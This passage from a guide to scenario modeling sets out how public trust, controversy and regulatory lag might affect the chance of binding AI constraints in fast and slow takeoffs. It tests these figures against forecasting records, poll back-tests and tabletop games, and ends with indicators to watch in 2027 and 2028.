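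The 38 percent is not a forecast, because Ray's model isn't calibrated either and its baseline lies close to the boundary between the two outcomes, where chance has the most influence. A cruder way of adding chance produced five kinds of outcome instead of two. In about one run in six, the agency cleared its backlog but the public had lost all faith in it. An AI company could likewise have excellent products and no legitimacy.

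A scenario writer can include a second resting level without adopting the rest of the model, for example by adding a rule that lowers T₁ by 5 points if trust stays below 35 percent for six months. Friedkin and Johnsen's equation permits this, since the baseline can reflect the media as well as a person's first opinion. With the reversed sign and γ + β at 0.9, the 100-unit accident keeps trust below 35 percent for only about four months, so the rule doesn't apply and trust recovers. At 0.98, trust stays below 35 percent for around three years, and some of the loss becomes permanent. Ray's result also suggests running such a model many times, because a single run near the threshold could end in either recovery or lasting loss.

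### Adding a monthly chance of a binding constraint

So far the model produces a level of trust and a level of controversy, and neither slows a developer down. The simplest link to politics is a chance, p, that a binding constraint passes in any given month. If p stays the same, then:

chance of a constraint within n months = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula multiplies together the chances that each month passes without a constraint, and subtracts the result from 1. When p, the monthly chance of a constraint, is 2 percent, the chance of a constraint is 17 percent over 9 months and 70 percent over 60. If an incident raises p to 6 percent, those chances rise to 43 percent and 98 percent.

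Neither monthly figure comes from data, but both are at least possible. A 2 percent monthly chance means an average wait of 50 months, close to the central estimate of 48 months for a federal law. A 6 percent chance means an average wait of about 17 months, which is how long Congress took to pass the oil spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* accident.

Under these figures, a constraint could pass in the same month as the incident. If hearings and drafting take at least six months, only the last three months of a 9-month takeoff count, and the chance falls from 43 percent back to 17. That assumes nothing can pass in the first six months. If older grievances could still produce a constraint at 2 percent a month during that time, the chance is 26 percent. The lag should be only the minimum time the procedure takes, because the average waits above already include procedural time. Adding a 48-month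 lag to a chance based on a 48-month wait would count the same delay twice.

### A fast run and a slow run

The 9-month run represents a fast takeoff like the one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, and the 60-month run represents a slow one. In another scenario, the modeler could use the length of the political window instead.

Both runs begin with the 100-unit accident and use the reversed sign, with γ + β at 0.9. In the fast run, trust falls from 41 to about 35 percent by the fifth month and has regained only about 1 point when the takeoff ends. In the slow run, trust is within half a point of its level before the accident after three years.

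If controversy fades, the extra pressure on politicians should fade with it. In the table's fading-pressure column, p starts at 6 percent and the extra 4 points shrink at the rate of the larger root, so p falls back toward 2 percent.

| Run | No incident (2% a month) | Incident, pressure lasts (6%) | Incident, pressure fades | Incident, pressure lasts, six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 9 months | 17% | 43% | 36% | 17% |
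| Slow, 60 months | 70% | 98% | 81% | 96% |

The fading matters more in the slow run, where it removes most of what the accident added. The 98 percent figure was never very believable, since it assumes legislators are as alarmed in the fifth year as in the first week. The lag matters far more in the fast run, and it makes the date of the accident important. If the accident happens at the start of the fourth month of the fast run, only six months remain, so with a six-month lag it has no effect on the chance of a constraint, however angry people are.

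For the model to include feedback, the constraint has to change later events. Suppose one passes in month 20 of the slow run and, like the very successful campaign against data centers described earlier, makes 12 months of progress take 14. The remaining 40 months of progress then take about 47, so the takeoff lasts 67 months instead of 60, leaving seven more months for accidents, elections and further constraints. In the fast run the same constraint would have almost no effect, because refusing permission for a data center reduces computing power only about two years later.

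In a full simulation, the modeler updates trust and controversy each month, draws at random whether an accident happens, sets p from the current level of controversy, draws whether a constraint passes, and adjusts the speed of development if it does. Running the simulation a few thousand times gives a range of outcomes. A spreadsheet is enough for this.

### Which input matters most

| Illustrative input | Change | Effect in the fast run | Effect in the slow run |
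|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of controversy, γ + β | 0.9 to 0.98 | Chance of a constraint rises from 36% to 41% | Rises from 81% to 94% |
| Monthly chance after an incident, pressure lasting | 2% to 6% | Rises from 17% to 43% | Rises from 70% to 98% |
| Minimum lag, pressure lasting | None to six months | Falls from 43% to 17% | Falls from 98% to 96% |

The first row uses the version in which political pressure fades.

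The path of trust depends most on γ + β, and the sign of α also matters a great deal once γ + β is close to 1. Whether distrust changes the takeoff depends most on the regulatory lag, because no value of the other inputs can make up for a lag longer than the time left. A modeler with a week for research should therefore spend most of it finding out how fast each institution could act, before refining the equations for trust.

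In a slow takeoff, the lag matters much less, and the result depends mainly on the monthly chance, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Raising that chance from 2 to 6 percent makes a constraint almost certain in the slow run, rather than fairly likely, and the polls don't show which figure is closer.

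## Testing the model and finding its errors

### The forecasting record so far

Forecasters have so far overestimated how much Americans would worry about AI, though their record is short. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025, mostly before the year began. One question asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, averaged over Gallup's last four monthly polls of the year. The share was about 0.4 percent when the survey opened.

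The forecasting site Metaculus estimated 1.15 percent for its question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, almost double the outcome of 0.625 percent. The median forecast for another version of the question was 2 percent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. A prediction of no change would have been more accurate than both.

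The same people were good at forecasting the technology. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI companies grew much faster than expected in 2025 while public concern hardly moved, so a model in which salience follows adoption would have predicted far too large a rise in concern.

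Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad. People like this may overestimate how many others share their concerns. Scenario writers are often like them, so they should suspect the same bias in themselves. The AI Futures Project's staff are a partial exception, since its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that those who published their scores did particularly well on this question.

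In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), the longer-range forecast for January 2028 fell from 19.3 percent in August 2025 to 11.7 percent by July 2026. Metaculus lists forecasters' reasons, including the public's focus on the economy, immigration and government, and three years of technology scoring below half a percent. Even 11.7 percent would be far above September's 1 percent, and would make AI about as salient as immigration is now.

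### What a hit or a miss shows

The 2025 miss is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, in which 20 percent of Americans name AI as the top problem after a memo leaks. That prediction depends on the leak, which hasn't happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, but none of those they graded were about public opinion.

Their result affects when to check the scenario's predictions. If events keep moving at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, counting from April 2025, the leak moves from October 2027 to about February 2029. A Gallup reading of 2 percent in January 2028 would then count against the scenario's dates, but not against its account of how people react to a scandal.

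A correct forecast can also mislead. Suppose salience reaches 12 percent in January 2028 because data centers have raised electricity bills. The Metaculus forecast would look excellent, but a model that predicted the same number by expecting job losses would be wrong about the cause.

Single probabilities are even harder to judge. In Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?*, traders using play money gave a 33 percent chance that at least 13 percent of Americans would see more good than harm in AI. The share of Americans who did fell to 9 percent. But an event with a 33 percent chance should fail to happen about two times in three, so a modeler would need dozens of such forecasts to judge the forecaster.

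### Predicting 2026 from earlier polls

The first test of a trust model is a back-test. The modeler fits it to polls from 2023 to 2025, predicts 2026, and compares the error with the errors of some very simple methods. For the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good, which Gallup put at 39 percent in 2026, the simple methods give:

| Method | Prediction for 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
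| Continue the trend from 2023 to 2025 | 26.5% | 12.5 points |
| Repeat the 2025 figure | 31% | 8 points |
| Average the 2023 and 2025 figures | 35.5% | 3.5 points |

Averaging wins here, though it might lose next year.

The central estimates from the earlier sections are also poor predictors of trust in businesses. At 2 points of trust per percentage point of unemployment, the year's AI layoffs should have lowered trust by less than 0.2 points. The high estimate gives a drop of 0.4 points, but trust fell by 4. Chance could explain most of the gap, so the miss doesn't refute the model.

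The model assumes that trust falls by 0.7 points for each one-point rise in the share of people expecting job losses. That figure was calculated from the 2026 survey, so its perfect fit to 2026 is not evidence for the model. It fits the previous year poorly. Between 2024 and 2025, the share expecting job losses fell from 75 to 73 percent, so trust should have risen by 1.4 points, but it rose by more than 4. Anyone with Gallup's full tables could also test the model on adults aged 45 to 59. The share of them expecting job losses rose by 9 points in 2026, so their trust should have fallen by about 6 points.

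Three annual readings can't determine the seven numbers in the worked example, because many combinations would fit the readings equally well. The modeler should therefore set the inputs from other evidence and use the polls only to reject bad ones. It also helps to write down the prediction for 2027 before Gallup publishes the result.

### Varying the inputs

The next test is to move each input across its range and see how much the outcome changes. Changing one input at a time is a good start, but it can hide combinations that matter. Take a nine-month takeoff with a 2 percent monthly chance of a binding constraint and a six-month minimum lag, so that only three months count:

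| Monthly chance | Minimum lag | Chance of a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Six months | 6% |
| 6% | Six months | 17% |
| 2% | None | 17% |
| 6% | None | 43% |

Each change adds about 11 points by itself, but the two together add 37. A modeler who tested them separately would conclude that politics hardly matters in a fast takeoff. It's better to draw all the inputs at random from their ranges a few thousand times, then look at which input values the extreme outcomes share.

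The ranges are probably too narrow. Some people in the 2025 survey gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent of the ranges for public concern contained it, but only 58 percent of the ranges for revenue did.

### Taking the variable out

A removal test compares the full model with a version in which accidents still happen but trust and political pressure don't respond to them. Both versions need the same accidents in the same months, or chance differences in accidents could be mistaken for an effect of trust.

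In the 60-month run with fading pressure, the response to the accident raises the chance of a constraint from 70 to 81 percent. If the constraint takes effect at once and makes 12 months of progress take 14, the takeoff lasts 64.1 months without the response and 65.8 with it, averaged over all the months in which the constraint might pass. Forecasters disagree about takeoff by years, so a difference of less than two months wouldn't justify including the variable in a scenario about the date of superintelligence. The increase of 11 percentage points might justify including it if the scenario is about whether Congress regulates AI.

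The test's result also depends on how strong the constraint is. If the constraint halved the speed of development, the response to the accident would add about 10 months instead of 1.6. The modeler should therefore decide what the constraint does, and how large a difference would matter, before running the test.

### Putting people in the political roles

A game might show whether a politician would behave as the model assumes, which equations can't do. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about competition to build advanced AI. In the version it describes, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses how to spend its research effort and takes at most two policy actions, without knowing what the others will do.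 A facilitator then works out the results. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

No team plays the public or a legislature, so the game can't test a trust variable. A modeler could add a team of legislators who lose their seats if they ignore voters, and have the facilitator announce the model's poll results each turn. The limit of two policy actions would be useful because legislators who deal with AI would have to neglect something else.

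The modeler could test whether trust changes decisions by running the game several times with high trust and several times with low trust, keeping everything else the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this an alternative conditions game. An easier option is a decision game, which takes an hour or two and works online. The facilitator might tell a former congressional aide that a hospital has lost its records and that AI companies' net approval is minus 40, then ask whether the aide's old boss would call a hearing. Asking again at minus 20 gives a rough idea of the approval level at which the answer changes.

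Games are weak evidence about probabilities, because the facilitator's beliefs influence much of what happens and players aren't risking their real careers. The game Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool, and its published lessons come from three senior facilitators' reflections. Modelers should treat a surprising move in a game as a reason to check an assumption, but shouldn't use it to set a number in the model.

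### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to assume that because people dislike AI, the issue is salient to them. Typically, a scenario cites a poll showing that people dislike AI, then has the issue decide an election. State of AI Report (2026) had predicted that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 midterm and governors' races. It graded this as partly right because the issue entered campaigns and critics won primaries, though the November results weren't in yet. Voters then rejected data centers in local ballots but gave AI little weight when choosing candidates. Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), yet in Gallup's September poll only 1 percent named the environment as the top problem.

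A model can also err the other way by treating Gallup's 1 percent for technology as indifference, because Gallup asks for the most important problem. In December 2025, 4 percent of Americans named healthcare in answer to that question. The same month, AP-NORC's *2026* asked people to list up to five priorities for the government, and 41 percent mentioned health care. AI could similarly be many people's fourth concern. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, would rather track AI's median rank among issues, but she knows of no regular poll that measures it.

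A scripted backlash, one that happens only because the plot needs it, is harder to spot because the story may still read well. One test is to substitute a milder scandal. If the writer's only objection is that the ending would no longer work, the backlash is scripted. A commenter objected to checking that every actor serves its own interests, because leaders such as Trump often act on whim. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan can rely on irrational behavior if the writer argues for it. The same standard should apply to voters. If laid-off workers forgive a company just before the final chapter, the writer should explain why.

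Some models assume that public opinion can only slow AI down. That is a bad assumption even in the United States, where a ban on public release could speed up AI research by freeing computers for it, and it may be badly wrong elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 59 percent of people worldwide say AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024. China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore are among the most optimistic countries, and a government there might become more popular by building AI faster.

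A model that copies American politics abroad usually has a foreign parliament do whatever Congress did a few months earlier. The same poll answer can also mean different things in different countries. Axios reports that Taiwan is the only country where a significantly larger share of people than in the United States name politics as the top problem. But Taiwan is under growing pressure from China, so an AI scandal there would compete with very different worries than one in the United States.

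Separate effects that add up to more than the total change are a sign of double counting. Suppose a modeler attributes 4 points of lost trust in 2026 to fear of job loss, 2 to small incidents and 1 to deepfakes. These total 7 points, but trust fell by only 4. Unless the modeler can name good news that raised trust by 3 points, at least one of the estimates is too large or includes part of another effect.

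### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The modeler should fix the exact poll question for each indicator in advance. Cotra predicted that optimists about AI would outnumber pessimists by 4 points at the end of 2026, based on polling by David Shor. The most recent net result on a similar YouGov question was minus 11, according to Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. When the figures differ this much, a modeler who chose the question after seeing the results could find support for very different trends.

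Tracking workers' fear for their own jobs is another way to test the model. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. If this share keeps rising while trust stays level, the model's assumed link between job fears and trust is probably wrong.

The thresholds below are judgments based mostly on the starting ranges. A major accident would be a reason to revise the model at any time, if someone had polled trust shortly before it.

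| When | Indicator | Reason to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Gallup's December 2026 share naming technology as the top problem | At 3% or more, raise the starting salience (Cotra's median forecast was 2%) |
| 2027 | Bentley-Gallup trust in businesses' use of AI | Below 22% or above 32%, re-estimate how fast trust changes |
| September 2027 | Workers who fear that technology will make their jobs obsolete | At 34% or more with no fall in trust, set the response to job loss to zero |
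| End of 2027 | A binding federal law on advanced AI | If Congress has passed one, shorten the 48-month federal lag |
| February 1, 2028 | Metaculus question on Gallup's January reading | Below 3%, don't make AI the main issue of the 2028 election; above 12%, raise the salience estimates |
| November 2028 | Voters who say AI was the main influence on their vote | If still about 1%, rely on local votes and regulators for constraints, not Congress |
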